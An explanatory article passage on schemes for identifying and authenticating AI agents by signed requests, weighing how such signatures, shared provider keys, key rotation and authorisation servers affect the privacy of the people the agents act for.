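In May 2026, scientists, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They called for infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace what each agent does. They also made traceable identity one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, alongside giving each agent as few permissions as possible. Their broad agreement doesn't cover which of the competing technical designs to use.

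### Does this make people trackable?

A signature that lets a marketplace recognise an agent also lets it keep a record of the agent's visits. Suppose the import business's agent compares prices at 30 suppliers, signing each request so that it can be checked against a key on the business's website. Each supplier learns who is asking, and one that knows how urgently the business needs stock might charge more. The suppliers could also combine their records.

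Meunier and Major acknowledge that their scheme reduces anonymity and that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person. They recommend keys that represent a company or a role. If an agent provider signs for all its customers with one key, a supplier sees only that one of them has visited. This protects people who use a popular service, but not a sole trader who runs her own agent, because her company's key also identifies her.

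They also suggest changing keys to make tracking harder, but this has little effect on a site that records the key's web address, which stays the same. The scheme relies on that unchanging address so that sites can still recognise an agent after its key changes.

It is better for the agent to reveal less at each stage. It could browse with its provider's shared key and present the owner's credential only when it places an order, since the marketplace needs her name and delivery address by then anyway. The authorisation server could also give her a different account number at each marketplace, although two marketplaces could still work out that she was the same customer by comparing delivery addresses.

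The authorisation server is a privacy risk too. If every marketplace checks with it that her permission is still valid, the server's operator learns where she shops and when. Short-lived tokens reduce this risk because marketplaces can check them without contacting the server, but the operator may still learn the marketplace's name when the server issues the token.

All these protections depend on signing remaining voluntary. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide, but they let each site decide how to treat unsigned requests. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests under this scheme, so a site that required signatures to keep out false agents could admit an agent but turn away its owner.
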